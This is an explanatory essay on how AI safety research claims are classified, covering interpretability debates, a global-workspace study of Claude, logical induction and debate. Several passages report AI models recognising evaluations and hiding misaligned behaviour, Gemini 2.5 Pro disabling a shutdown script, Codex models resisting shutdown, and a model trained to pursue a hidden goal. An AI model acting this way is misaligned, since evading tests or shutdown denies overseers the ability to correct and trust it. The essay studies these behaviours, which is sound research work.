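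GPT-3 scored 0.656 on the safety task, better than the crowd workers, but this is weaker evidence than it seems. GPT-2, a much smaller and older model, also scored slightly above them, at 0.612. The data for each paper include where it appeared, so a model might do fairly well just by learning that Alignment Forum posts usually qualify. GPT-3 is also far behind current models, so its result doesn't show what they can do. Even with a newer model, if nobody knows how often experts agree with the labels, a disagreement between the model and a label might be an error in either one.

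More recent projects give the models clearer rules and add human checks. *Who Annotates in NLP?* (2026), a study of how language-processing papers report human labelling, uses instructions that work like a codebook. The instructions show right and wrong answers side by side, warn that one paper may describe several labelling efforts, and let the model answer "Not reported" when a paper gives no measure of agreement. That last option is useful in any codebook, because a coder who must fill every field has a reason to invent an answer.

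For the AfricaNLP survey, language models proposed the labels and people approved them. This is faster than coding by hand, but someone who sees a plausible label first may accept it even if they would have chosen another. Human approval is therefore weaker evidence for a label than agreement between two people who coded independently.

LINEAGE directly tests several strategies for inferring a paper's type against human labels for 230 papers. The types are methodology, benchmark and survey. None is meant for a paper that mainly explains something, so even a perfect score wouldn't show that a model can tell understanding from technique. A team that wants to use a model for that purpose should have two people code a few hundred claims, then compare the model's labels with theirs in each category.

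Overall accuracy isn't enough to judge a classifier, because mistakes that go mostly one way distort the total. Suppose half of 1,000 claims are about understanding, and a model labels 95% of the technique claims correctly but only 75% of the understanding claims. It is 85% accurate overall, yet it labels only 40% of the claims as being about understanding. Classifying 100,000 such claims would make the estimate more precise without correcting this error. Running the same model twice wouldn't reveal the problem either, since both runs would tend to make the same mistakes.

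The Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety shows what can go wrong even when people watch the language models closely. For the 2025 edition, the reviewers gathered all preprints with phrases such as "AI safety" in the title or abstract, the papers of about 120 safety researchers, and posts from two forums. A search for "alignment" also returned papers on sequence indexing, which they had to remove. A language model then filtered more than 3,000 links for relevance and assigned them to agendas.

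The reviewers found that the model had systematically left things out, so they went back to a more cautiously filtered list, checked all of it by hand and reclassified the papers. They also asked a model to revise their list of agendas to fit the papers, and tried automated clustering, but judged that neither worked well. They give no figures for these failures, so it's hard to say how poorly the models performed or whether better instructions would have helped.

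Some errors still got through. After publication, someone from AE Studio, whose research has its own entry, reported that all three papers listed there had correct links but invented titles. A critique listed in the same entry didn't seem to exist, and its web address was an obvious placeholder. The reviewers had limited the models to one simple task at a time, including extracting details about each paper and doing the final formatting. The invented titles probably came from one of these steps.

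Other projects face the same risk. ETO uses language models to write titles and summaries for the clusters in its *Research and Patent Clusters Dataset*, runs a second automated check on them, and has people inspect some of them. It still warns in the documentation that false ones may remain. An automated link check would have missed the errors in the AE Studio entry. To find them, somebody had to open each page and compare its title with the one in the review.

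## Whether interpretability should explain models or build tools

Coders can record whether an interpretability paper explains a model or offers a tool, but they can't tell from the totals which goal researchers should pursue. Interpretability researchers disagree about this, and their disagreement sharpened in 2025, after sparse autoencoders did badly on a practical task.

### What researchers expected from sparse autoencoders

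Each number in a language model's internal activity tends to help represent many unrelated concepts. Sparse autoencoders split this activity into components, and the most ambitious hope was that these components would be the concepts the model itself uses. Anyone could then see what a model was representing at any moment, including whether it was only pretending to share its developers' aims.

Nobody has a list of a model's true concepts to compare an autoencoder's components with, and perhaps no such list exists. Researchers therefore mostly judged autoencoders by how accurately they reproduced the original activity with only a few components active. A better score doesn't show that the components are the right ones or that they are useful.

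### Harmful requests in disguise

In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported a different kind of test. They reasoned that if autoencoders would one day help with hard problems, they should already help with some task that people could describe without mentioning interpretability. They chose detecting when a user wants something harmful.

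They trained classifiers to make this judgement from the internal activity of Gemma 2, one of Google's open models. The 4,046 training prompts included harmful requests wrapped in jailbreaks and innocent requests that looked harmful, such as one to count the words in a dangerous instruction. They then tested the classifiers on 3,850 prompts from other datasets, which used jailbreaks and ways of making innocent requests look harmful that weren't in the training data.

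The baseline was a linear probe, which takes a weighted sum of all the numbers in the model's activity. The other classifiers could use only one or a few autoencoder components. The team expected the linear probe to do better on familiar prompts because it had more freedom to fit them. They expected the autoencoder classifiers to do better on unfamiliar prompts, since a classifier built from a few meaningful concepts should be less likely to pick up accidental patterns in the training data.

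Each score below is the chance that a classifier rates a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Classifier | Familiar prompts | Unfamiliar prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 1.0 | 0.999 |
| One autoencoder component | Much worse, even on the training data | Worse, though close in some cases |
| Several components | Nearly perfect | Clearly worse than the linear probe |
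| Linear probe on the autoencoder's reconstruction | Almost the same as the linear probe | Lower by about 0.04 to 0.05 |

The autoencoder did worse where the team had expected it to do better. Training it further on chat data closed only about half of the gap. The last row suggests that the autoencoder fell short partly because it was discarding some of the information that identified harmful requests.

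This result is strong evidence against the claim that autoencoders are an advance in technique, because they lost to a baseline that needs little compute on a task chosen to suit them. It is weaker evidence about whether autoencoders find a model's real concepts. Smith and colleagues point out that the model may have no simple concept of harmful intent. In that case, an autoencoder could describe the model correctly and still be a poor detector. After seeing the results, they were no longer sure that even a perfect autoencoder should have beaten the baseline.

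The autoencoder did help the team find a flaw in their data. One of the components that best separated harmful from harmless prompts seemed to respond to question marks, and the team realised that only their harmless examples contained questions. They corrected the data before running the comparison, so the linear probe benefited too. But Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, matched this kind of success with simple methods that used no autoencoder. Their follow-up post, *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, reports that autoencoders did not consistently beat baselines even under difficult conditions, and that accurate reconstruction may be a poor guide to usefulness. However, a team at Anthropic found a slight advantage for autoencoders in detecting biology-related misuse.

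When a simple method matches an autoencoder, researchers learn that the task was easier than it looked. They also have some reason to think that looking inside a model helps with fewer tasks than they had hoped. Google DeepMind's team made autoencoder research a lower priority and suggested that the field had invested too much in it, but kept using autoencoders to explore puzzling behaviour.

### The pragmatic case

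In December 2025, Neel Nanda's team at Google DeepMind drew a broader conclusion in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. The team had tried to reverse-engineer networks as completely as possible. It now starts from a goal that would help make very capable AI safe, which it calls a North Star. It then looks for a proxy task, which is a measurable task on today's models that stands in for that goal. A proxy task is good enough if success on it would convince the team of progress toward the goal. The team tries the simplest methods first, such as changing the prompt or reading the model's written reasoning, and develops new ones only when those fail.

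Their main reasons concern what has changed and what hasn't. Models now do things that were hypothetical a few years ago, such as recognising that they are being tested, so researchers have better proxies to work with. Complete reverse-engineering, on the other hand, still looks far off:

- Autoencoders leave part of a model's activity unexplained, and this error shows no sign of going away.
- Networks are redundant, so disabling one part often doesn't give a clean answer.
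- Models increasingly work through long chains of reasoning and use outside tools, which most existing interpretability methods handle badly.

The team spent much of 2024 on autoencoders. They also think they would have progressed faster if they had tested them on proxy tasks instead of relying on reconstruction error. They learned little from reducing that error because nobody knew how much was acceptable.

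Google DeepMind's main example comes from Anthropic. Before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic ran its usual alignment tests and found that the rate of misaligned behaviour had fallen to 0%, but the model had also become much better at recognising tests. Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic took a direction in the model's activity associated with being tested and subtracted it while the model ran, and the rate rose to about 8%. The team had found the direction from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and autoencoders did no better. The direction may also have carried something related to misalignment, in which case subtracting it would have caused the bad behaviour instead of revealing it. Google DeepMind doubts this but says researchers should check for it.

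In another case, a Google DeepMind team studied Gemini 2.5 Pro as it worked through mathematics problems. The model was warned that it would be shut down partway through, and it sometimes disabled the shutdown script. Its written reasoning suggested confusion about whether finishing the problems or allowing the shutdown took priority. The team added a sentence saying that shutdown took priority, and the model then always complied. This is a claim to understanding, supported by an intervention, that the team reached without looking inside the model. The explanation doesn't cover every model, since the research group Palisade found that some Codex models occasionally resisted shutdown even with the clearer instruction.

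The two cases fit into different cells of a table that Google DeepMind uses to define the field.

| | To explain behaviour | For other purposes |
|---|---|---|
| **Looks inside the model** | Mechanistic interpretability | Work with internals, such as the Sonnet 4.5 test |
| **Doesn't look inside** | Black-box interpretability, such as the shutdown study | Ordinary machine learning |

The team used to work only in the top left cell and now includes every cell except the bottom right. This table classifies claims more usefully than the Shallow Review's single "cognitive" label for pragmatic interpretability, because it separates what researchers look at from what they want to achieve.

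Google DeepMind also distinguishes between contributions to methodology and to understanding, which is almost the same as the distinction between technique and understanding. A new method has to beat baselines, while an explanation has to produce non-obvious predictions that turn out to be right. For example, some of Nanda's students found components that seemed to respond only to people, places or things that the model knew facts about. Changing these components could make the model invent an answer about something unfamiliar, or say "I don't know" to an easy question. The team nevertheless value this work mostly as evidence that autoencoders can find things nobody was looking for. They argue that detailed facts about today's models may not apply to later ones, so most of interpretability's contributions to safety are about method.

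### The case for full understanding

Researchers who still want to understand neural networks completely give two main reasons. The first is that two explanations can predict the same behaviour. A scheming model and a well-aligned one might give the same answers to every test question. The second is that each behavioural experiment gives only a little information and can easily mislead. These researchers compare such experiments to debugging a program by printing a few values at a time. A proper debugger shows the program's internal state and can expose several wrong assumptions at once.

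Their second reason is that future systems will probably differ a lot from current ones. People who know why a safety method works are more likely to have one that keeps working, or at least to get a warning before it fails. Someone who found a method by trying things until the bad behaviour stopped can't tell when it will stop working. Their concern is failures like the one in GPT-4.1, where a classroom framing brought back misalignment.

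They also reject the suggestion that progress in ambitious work can't be measured. Every existing method scores zero on the strictest proposed tests of an explanation, so researchers use weaker tests and gradually make them stricter. Their main evidence of progress is a comparison of circuits, the parts of a network that together produce a behaviour. In 2022, researchers described a circuit for a simple language task that used more than two dozen attention heads, the units that move information between words. Each head has 64 channels, for a total of more than 1,500, and the description left out another large part of the network. Researchers at OpenAI have since explained behaviours of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons. They also used a slightly stricter test to show that the rest of the network wasn't needed.

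This is progress, but the two results aren't directly comparable. The OpenAI team trained new models with very few connections to make their circuits easy to find, whereas the 2022 team studied an existing model. Supporters acknowledge that this method can't scale to the most capable models by itself. They hope to build a fully interpretable equivalent of GPT-1, OpenAI's small language model from 2018, and apply what they learn to larger models.

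A sceptic replied that nobody could ever fully understand a large model, because to be sure of even one answer about it, a person would have to rule out hidden structure anywhere in the network that might change that answer. The sceptic also found it hard to see how the goal differs from the pragmatic one if it is only to get more reliable answers than other methods give. A supporter answered that a research programme whose current results look very limited can still be promising if it might succeed after ten years of work, perhaps with a great deal of help from AI.

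Potts makes a more general case for ambition. He argues that neural networks are closed systems that people designed, so they should be easier to understand than living things, which biologists haven't given up on. This is encouraging but not a strong argument, because people designed the training procedure but not the algorithms networks learn from it. Potts's history of the field is more persuasive. For example, he credits the discovery of induction heads, which help a model continue a pattern it has already seen, with leading to better designs for a different kind of language model. But those were gains in capability, and in August 2025 he still had no comparable success in safety to cite. The Sonnet 4.5 test is a plausible candidate, though it relied on very little understanding.

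### Galileo's telescope

*In Defense of Curiosity* (Bau, 2025) answers the pragmatic proposal with the history of the telescope. By 1600, glassmakers on the Venetian island of Murano could make spectacle lenses, which let people with poor eyesight keep reading and working. In 1608, a Dutch spectacle-maker combined lenses into a spyglass. Galileo heard about it the following year, ground lenses from Murano glass, and increased the magnification from three times to twenty. Venice's senators saw the spyglass's military value and doubled his salary. He then pointed it at the sky, where nobody had a practical reason to look, and the moons he saw around Jupiter became evidence that the Earth isn't the centre of everything.

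David Bau, who runs an interpretability laboratory, thinks that AI offers a similar opportunity. Until now, the human mind was the only full example of thinking that people could study. They now have a second one, which they can take apart. Bau wants some researchers to ask what thinking is, even if they can't say how the answer will be useful. He doesn't object to practical work, and his own laboratory studies how to detect a gap between what a model outputs and what it represents internally.

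A reader objected that Galileo wasn't idly curious, since he had been working on the major scientific questions of his day and hoped the telescope would help. Bau agreed and revised the post. The revised story supports curiosity directed at an important question, which is closer to Google DeepMind's advice to explore settings where useful discoveries seem likely. Galileo's discovery also depended on a practical industry, in which craftsmen had spent years improving lenses for customers who wanted to read.

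A commenter on Google DeepMind's post went further, doubting that Newton or Darwin could have predicted how their theories would change the world, especially before they had thought of them. If they had considered only plans likely to produce results within ten years, they might never have started. On this view, asking for a theory of change for every project will steer people away from the most important discoveries.

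Other readers gave two answers. One was that most progress comes from many modest improvements, so people who think such improvements can reduce the danger should usually pursue them. The commenter replied that this relies on luck, because engineering without deep understanding can also do harm. The other answer was that open-ended curiosity drove much of the AI research that created the danger.

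Newton and Darwin are also a biased sample, because we remember the curious people whose questions led to discoveries. We would also have to count those whose questions didn't to know whether curiosity is a good policy. Google DeepMind's team concedes that undirected research may produce more of the biggest breakthroughs, and wants part of the field to keep doing it. But the team expects too many people to choose it, because researchers enjoy it.

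The Sonnet 4.5 test is an awkward example for a policy of starting from proxy tasks. It began when Lindsey's team wondered what would happen if they made the model think it was in real use. Lindsey told Google DeepMind that he finds objective tasks helpful for checking a result at the end but not for finding it. The pragmatists suggest that it makes sense for his team to explore because they have unusually good judgement and early access to new models. If so, the two-week rule is for people in worse positions and doesn't describe how the pragmatists' best example came about.

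### Whether metrics crowd out understanding

In 2026, a critic of the pragmatic approach argued that it judges researchers both on whether they learned something about how a model works and on whether they improved a safety measure. Looking inside a model takes a lot of time and resources, and evaluators compare the results with those of less demanding methods that don't involve it. The critic predicted that only research that improved the measure would survive, and that people would eventually stop asking separately whether anyone had learned anything.

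The critic's example is a recent method in which one language model describes another's internal activity in words. Its inventors say that nobody can trace a description back to the part of the activity that led to it, and that the describing model might make inferences that go beyond the activity. An auditor might therefore read that a model was thinking about being tested when it wasn't. In that case, the method would fail as an explanation and could also fail as a monitoring tool.

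In principle, pragmatists can score understanding and technique separately, because proxy tasks can test understanding. In one experiment, a team trained a model to pursue a hidden goal, and other researchers who didn't know the goal tried to discover it. This was close to a direct test of whether people can discover a model's goal, but it was imperfect because the researchers' data included some obviously suspicious training documents that a good search tool could find. Google DeepMind also requires methods, but not explanations, to beat baselines.

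The critic could accept all this and still predict that reviewers and managers will come to care only about the number that is easier to compare. Nobody has tested this prediction. A team could do so by recording each kind of claim separately in interpretability papers from before and after 2025, then checking whether well-supported explanations became rarer. They would still have to separate the effect of metrics from the effects of other changes in those years.

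### Three disagreements

The two sides often seem to be arguing about a single question, but they disagree about at least three.

| Question | Pragmatic view | Ambitious view | Useful evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| What counts as progress? | Success on a task outside interpretability, or a prediction that comes true | Simpler and more faithful accounts of how a network computes | Whether gains on interpretability's own measures lead to gains elsewhere |
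| What is achievable? | Partial understanding that is good enough to use | Full understanding of small models, then of larger ones | Whether accounts stay simple and faithful as models grow |
| What should people fund now? | Mostly work that pays off within about ten years | Some work that may need longer, or a lot of help from AI | How many people already do each kind of work, and how soon dangerous systems will arrive |

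Whether interpretability should explain models or build tools is partly a choice of values, because someone who wants to know how networks compute can reasonably count an explanation as progress even if nobody uses it. But many people justified work on autoencoders by saying it would prove useful, which can be tested. Years of better reconstruction scores brought few practical gains, so reconstruction was probably a poor measure of progress towards useful tools.

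Evidence bears most directly on the second question. A complete and faithful account of GPT-1 would show that full understanding is possible for at least one working language model, but failing to produce one would never show that it is impossible. Nanda's pessimism also depends on timing. In a 2025 interview with the podcast host Robert Wiblin, he said he saw no path to deep and reliable understanding before competition pushes companies to deploy AI systems as capable as people. Someone who expects those systems decades from now could agree with him about the technical obstacles and still fund the work.

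The funding question depends on what everyone else is doing. The Google DeepMind team wants the next researcher, not the whole field, to be more pragmatic, and says it is hard to tell whether ambitious reverse-engineering is overcrowded. A survey could help settle that, but not how much a small chance of deep understanding is worth compared with a better monitor next year. If his livelihood depended on judging a model's risk, Potts would rely on large-scale behavioural testing for now and invest in interpretability for when models or attackers get past those tests.

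### Words a model hasn't said

A result from July 2026 is a good test of these positions because it offers both an explanation and several tools. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) studied Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. They started from a neuroscience theory that most of the brain's processing is unconscious and only a small part is shared through a "global workspace", which makes it available for speech and deliberate reasoning. They claim that the model has a small set of internal representations with a similar function, which it can report, hold in mind and reason with. They take no position on whether the model has experiences.

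To find the representations, they built a tool called the Jacobian lens, or J-lens. It works as follows:

1. Take the model's activity *h* at layer ℓ and position *t* in a text, and calculate how a tiny change there would alter the final layer's activity at that position and every later one.
2. Average these effects over many positions and a thousand texts: J_ℓ = average of (∂h_final,t′ ÷ ∂h_ℓ,t), for all t′ ≥ t. The average removes effects that are peculiar to one context.
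3. Multiply any new activity at that layer by J_ℓ, and use the model's own output step to turn the result into a score for every word in its vocabulary.

The highest-scoring words are those that the activity generally makes the model more likely to say, now or later. When Gurnee and colleagues asked the model to count to five while introspecting, it simply counted, but the lens also showed words such as "halfway" and "thoughts". They use the term "J-space" for the part of the model's activity made up of a few such words.

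A readable list of words alone is weak evidence, since untrained networks also had high interpretability scores. Interventions give much stronger evidence. Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues (2026), in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, describe one in which the model read a Spanish passage and researchers replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the J-space. When questioned, the model said the passage was in French, gave "Bonjour" as the word for hello, and named the franc as the old currency. But when it only had to continue the passage, it kept writing in Spanish.

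The last result is the most informative because it shows that the swap had a selective effect. If the swap had simply switched the model to French, the continuation would have changed too. The change in what the model says is not surprising, because the lens picks out activity by its influence on later words. Removing the strongest J-space contents was also selective, damaging flexible reasoning but leaving most basic abilities intact. The J-space also held steps that the model never wrote down. When the model silently worked out 3² − 2 while writing an unrelated sentence, 9 appeared in the J-space and then 7.

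The evidence strongly supports the claim that a small part of the model's activity, less than 10% of the variation in any layer, has a special role in reporting and reasoning. The comparison with the brain is less secure. In people, information seems to enter the workspace all at once or not at all, and Dehaene and colleagues thought the first draft hadn't shown this in the model. Later analyses found that the J-space quickly settles on one reading of ambiguous evidence, but the brain's workspace also relies on circulating signals, which the model largely lacks. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge these differences. They also say the lens is only approximate and, in its basic form, misses concepts that take more than one vocabulary item to express.

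Anthropic invited the commentaries, so they aren't fully independent. Anthropic says Nanda's commentary includes an independent replication of some of the findings on an open-weight model, which outsiders can download and inspect.

Gurnee and colleagues have already used the lens in safety tests. It showed "fake" and "fictional" when the model recognised an evaluation, and removing those representations could bring out malicious behaviour that the model otherwise concealed. As with the earlier Sonnet 4.5 test, the change might cause some of the behaviour it appears to reveal. In a model the team had trained to write malicious code, the lens showed "secretly" and "trick". That is a good sign, but the team already knew what was wrong with the model, which an auditor usually wouldn't.

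This result gives both sides some support. The project began with a broad scientific question and no proxy task, as Bau and the commenter would have liked. It then tested its explanation with interventions whose effects are visible in the model's answers, as the pragmatists ask. The explanation is still far from complete reverse-engineering, because it leaves out most of the model's activity.

The explanation also led to a new training method. If a model reasons with representations of things it might say, then teaching it what to say could change how it reasons even when it doesn't say it. Gurnee and colleagues trained the model to state ethical principles when someone interrupted it and asked it to reflect. Its behaviour also improved when nobody interrupted it, which they had not trained directly. Words such as "honest" and "integrity" appeared in the J-space, and removing them undid most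 of the improvement. This is good evidence for the explanation, because it predicted an effect that few people would have expected and the team tested the proposed cause by removing it. To count as a better technique, the method would also have to outperform training the model directly on examples of good behaviour.

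## Mathematical and conceptual theory whose practical use is disputed

Researchers in agent foundations usually have no system to experiment on, whereas interpretability researchers can test an explanation by changing something inside a model and watching what happens. Many agent foundations researchers say their work produces clearer thinking about agency, goals and reasoning, and that this is progress even before anyone applies it. Critics ask how anyone could tell whether such progress has occurred.

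### Deconfusion

MIRI calls this kind of progress "deconfusion". Nate Soares (2018), in *2018 Update: Our New Research Directions*, defines it as making it possible to think about a topic "without continuously accidentally spouting nonsense". In his example, the best mathematicians of 1700 were confused about how 8 plus infinity could still be infinity, and about what happens when you subtract infinity from both sides of that equation. Georg Cantor and others later worked out coherent concepts, which students can now learn without being better mathematicians than those of 1700.

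Soares thinks researchers are in the same position as those earlier mathematicians when they talk about aiming a powerful AI system at a chosen task. A program that plays Go seems unlikely to take over the world however much computing power it has, because it reasons about a board and not about the real world. But reasoning about the real world is hard to define. It can't require a correct physical theory, since ancient people reasoned about the world without one. Researchers need to be able to state this difference if a safety argument depends on it.

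The underlying claim is that nobody can deliberately engineer a property they can't yet state. A commenter in another discussion made the same point by comparing AI with aircraft. Early aircraft designers could describe what they wanted, which was a heavier-than-air machine that stayed off the ground for some minutes. The commenter had no such description of a safe AI, and so couldn't have recognised one if given it.

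Frances Arnold improved an enzyme without knowing why her mutations worked, but she could say what she wanted the enzyme to do and test whether it did. The deconfusion argument concerns cases where people can't do even that. Its weak point is that people can often state part of what they want. Developers who can't define safety can still say that a model shouldn't cheat on programming tests, and work on preventing it.

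Soares worries that partial targets won't be enough. Evolution selected humans for spreading their genes, yet people use birth control. Developers could likewise build very capable systems by trial and error, without a coherent concept of their aim, and find that the systems' goals only loosely match the training target. Much of the disagreement between the two sides is about whether many partial targets could add up to a safe system.

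In *Arguments about Highly Reliable Agent Designs*, Rice and Manheim (2022) separate four arguments about MIRI's theoretical programme and find that its supporters and critics often had different ones in mind.

| Argument | What the theory has to deliver | Main objections |
|---|---|---|
| Incidental utility | Some insight relevant to safety | It may speed up AI development too |
| Deconfusion | Clearer concepts, with or without an exact theory | Other research also clarifies concepts, and inexact ones are too remote from real systems to help |
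| Precise specification | A theory exact enough to build at least one safe system | Good reasoning may be too messy for an exact theory, or the theory too costly to use |
| Prediction | A theory exact enough to predict what any AI system will do | The same as for precise specification |

People who make any of the last three arguments also hold that alignment is hopeless without this research, which is a much stronger claim than that the research would be useful. Rice and Manheim found no MIRI researcher who made the prediction argument, although some critics seem to be answering it. Daniel Dewey, who worked for the funder Open Philanthropy, objected that earlier mathematical theories of ideal reasoning didn't seem applicable to real AI systems. This is a good objection to a theory meant as a blueprint, but a weaker one to Soares's position, since he says the solutions aren't meant to show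 directly how to build anything.

### Logical induction

MIRI's work on logical induction shows what this kind of theory can achieve. It addresses a gap in probability theory, which explains how to learn from observations but not how to learn by thinking.

Someone who hasn't calculated the 87,653rd digit of π would sensibly give a 10% chance that it is a 7. But if it is a 7, that fact follows logically from any statement, including 1 + 1 = 2, and the laws of probability don't allow a statement to be less probable than one that implies it. A perfect reasoner would therefore have to be as sure of the digit as of 1 + 1 = 2. Standard probability theory in effect describes someone who already knows every logical consequence of what they know, and no person or computer does.

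Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016), in *Logical Induction*, proposed a standard for reasoners with limited time. It treats their probabilities as prices in a market:

1. Every logical sentence has a share that is worth $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false.
2. The reasoner's probability for a sentence is the price at which anyone can buy or sell that share. The reasoner updates its prices every day, while a slow process proves one theorem after another.
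3. Traders may use any strategy that a computer can generate in polynomial time, which roughly means without an explosion in computing time.
4. The reasoner is a "logical inductor" if no such trader can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount.

Suppose that, for every large *n*, a reasoner set a price of 30 cents on a share that pays a dollar if the *n*th digit of π is a 7. A trader who sold one share for each digit would keep gaining about 20 cents a share on average, indefinitely. A logical inductor must therefore settle on a price of about 10 cents, unless there is some quick way to predict the digits. For the same reason, it can't keep setting prices that total more than a dollar for pairs of statements that a trader can see are incompatible.

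Garrabrant and colleagues proved that a computer program can meet this criterion, and that a reasoner that meets it has many other good properties. Its beliefs become logically consistent in the limit. It learns patterns among mathematical statements long before it could prove the statements one by one. It also forms accurate beliefs about its own beliefs without running into the paradoxes of self-reference.

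These properties matter because the researchers didn't choose them all to suit their own theory. They point out that nobody knew what would count as a satisfactory solution, so people had been listing conditions that a good reasoner should meet, some of them since at least 1950. One condition is that a reasoner should never be certain of a mathematical claim without a proof. A single criterion that implies many conditions other people proposed is better supported than one its inventors merely find appealing.

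The program itself has no practical use, and Garrabrant and colleagues call their account "ultimately impractical". It wastes computing resources and can't direct them to particular questions. Its guarantees hold only in the long run, and the bounds on how long that takes are poor. Two years later, Soares used the result to think about AI rather than to build or test a system. He valued it as a clue to why people say "probably" about mathematics, which might matter because AI systems could come to reason in a similar way.

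Someone classifying the paper should separate three claims. The theorems are certain if the proofs are correct. The claim that the criterion captures part of what good reasoning is for a limited thinker is about understanding, and the criterion's fit with the older conditions supports it. Neither proof nor data supports the hope that any of this will help to align an AI system.

### Conceptual and applied research

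Some researchers have tried to get this work recognised by distinguishing it from experimental work. In *Alignment Research = Conceptual Alignment Research + Applied Alignment Research*, Adam Shimi (2021) counts deconfusion, and the search for solutions to the problems it reveals, as conceptual research. Applied research means testing these ideas experimentally and adapting existing fields such as reinforcement learning. Shimi thinks the field needs both, because researchers with only concepts would know what to do but couldn't do it in time, while those with only experiments would be good at building models but wouldn't know what to be careful of.

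He drew the line for a practical reason. When he proposed a journal or conference for alignment research, others told him that machine-learning conferences were becoming friendlier to safety papers. He came to see that this was true mainly of applied work. Even one of the people who disagreed with him had given logical induction and debate as examples of work that was very hard to publish.

Rob Bensinger of MIRI replied that he wasn't sure where MIRI's research belonged. It was so far from current AI systems that he would normally have called it conceptual. But since 2017 some of MIRI's researchers had been writing software to test ideas about entirely new foundations for optimisation, and Shimi's definition of applied research included testing ideas by experiment. Shimi answered that he was classifying research, not researchers, so the software experiments were applied and the rest was conceptual.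 Bensinger then suggested two scales, one from current to novel kinds of AI and the other from whiteboard work to coding, so that MIRI's researchers could move from mathematics to programming and still be working on novel AI.

Bensinger's scales describe MIRI better, but neither scheme shows what a piece of research has achieved. Conceptual research in Shimi's sense could include both an account of what deception is and a proposal for preventing it, and experiments could support either. Shimi warns against treating formality as the achievement. He values the clearer idea and sees the mathematics as a tool for reaching it, though a formal model can easily look more serious than the intuition it came from.

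### Recognising progress without an application

If formality doesn't show that a concept has improved, and there is no application yet, people need some other sign. *Conceptual Progress in Science* (De Benedetto, 2025) tests three philosophical theories of what that sign might be against five episodes that scholars already regard as progress. Larry Laudan looked for fewer conceptual problems, such as contradictions and ambiguities. Philip Kitcher looked for terms that pick out real kinds of things more clearly. Ingo Brigandt asks whether a concept better serves the goal for which scientists use it.

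| Episode | Laudan | Kitcher | Brigandt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copernicus's astronomy | Fits | Fits | Partly |
| Implicit memory in psychology | Doesn't fit | Partly | Fits |
| National well-being as more than GDP | Partly | Doesn't fit | Fits |
| The abstract concept of a group in mathematics | Partly | Fits | Doesn't fit |
| The formal definition of an algorithm | Fits | Fits | Partly |

None of the theories fits all five, and De Benedetto concludes that a concept can progress along either of two dimensions. It can become a better general tool for storing information and drawing inferences, which he calls cognitive enhancement, or it can become better suited to a community's particular goals, which he calls pragmatic optimisation.

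The measures of well-being that supplemented GDP made the concept messier but served economists' aims better. By contrast, the mathematical concept of a group became tidier. Nineteenth-century mathematicians defined groups differently in number theory, geometry and algebra, until a single set of axioms replaced these definitions and unified many of their results. De Benedetto argues that no specific goal of the mathematicians required this change.

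Logical induction looks most like the group concept, because it replaced a list of separate demands with one criterion. But the formal definition of an algorithm of 1936 sets a higher standard. It let mathematicians settle several questions they had already asked, including whether a mechanical procedure could decide every problem in a basic system of logic. A sceptic could reasonably ask theorists to name in advance which open questions a new concept should settle. That test would be demanding, but it would not require a practical application.

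De Benedetto's theory is less helpful for judging new work. All five episodes are successes recognised years later, so they are a poor guide to how a promising but useless concept looks at the time. A funder who wants to reduce harm from AI cares about pragmatic optimisation, so logical induction could be a real cognitive improvement and still be a poor use of a safety budget. De Benedetto expects that improving a concept in one of these ways will often improve it in the other, and MIRI's case depends on this happening for alignment.

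### Sceptics and their critics

Soares conceded that outsiders had to rely mostly on abstract argument, with only weak support from demonstrations, to judge whether MIRI's results reflected deconfusion. This difficulty led Carlsmith to treat conceptual research as a separate category.

In *Is theory good or bad for AI safety?*, Dmitry Vaintrob says he thinks nobody will understand AI well enough for safety without more theory. But many of the theoretical projects he has looked at seem to him to be excuses for scientists to get AI funding for a favourite subject, or fashionable words with no content. People who notice this sometimes overreact and dismiss even mild new ideas that would improve known methods. Good theorists can also fall into "elegance traps", where they keep extending a programme long after it has stopped producing anything new.

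Vaintrob also argues that past successes wouldn't settle whether theory is useful, because it is hard to say which parts of a mobile phone would not exist without the theory of relativity, or how biology would differ if Darwin's theory had arrived 50 years later. Mathematicians and physicists have built up shared judgement about which theories are worth pursuing, but he thinks AI researchers have to develop theirs almost from scratch. He complains that funders meanwhile distribute millions of dollars based on little more than slogans that theory is good or bad.

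Another sceptic expects experiments to make up the vast majority of the technical work needed to prevent an AI takeover, and to deserve most of the credit. She makes an exception for one group's theory, but says that her husband founded the group, so others might reasonably view its work as she views other theory. She also finds much experimental work disappointing, partly because the people doing it don't share her view of the problem and so study difficulties she considers less central. This slightly strengthens the case for theory, because deciding which difficulties are central is partly conceptual work.

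Another argument is that mathematical proofs have contributed little to making deep learning more capable, so they are unlikely to make it safer either. A critic replied that theory had shaped machine learning for decades, until deep learning overtook it by producing more capable systems. Safety might require giving up some capability, the critic argued, so the older methods could still be useful. The critic added that purely theoretical arguments had identified failures that later appeared in real systems, and that researchers regularly design attacks on image classifiers in theory before trying them.

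The two sides are partly addressing different questions, so both could be right. The sceptics doubt that theory will supply usable methods, while the reply about predicted failures shows at most that it can supply understanding. That reply would be stronger with particular cases, because a prediction is much stronger evidence when someone can show that it was specific and came before the failure.

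### Debate and its theorems

Debate is a good case for following an idea from theorem to technique because both theorists and experimenters have worked on it for years. The PSPACE result in *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) depends on the structure of the debate.

Any problem in PSPACE can be turned into a game of limited length in which two players take turns and a judge can quickly tell from the final position who won. The judge never has to examine all the ways the game could have gone, because each player has a reason to choose moves that expose the other's mistakes.

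*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from programming. One AI system submits a large change to some software, and another claims that a function in it returns the wrong value. The first defends the function by tracing through it. The second disputes a step that relies on a software library, and they end up disagreeing about which version of the library is installed. A person can check the version without reading the rest of the code.

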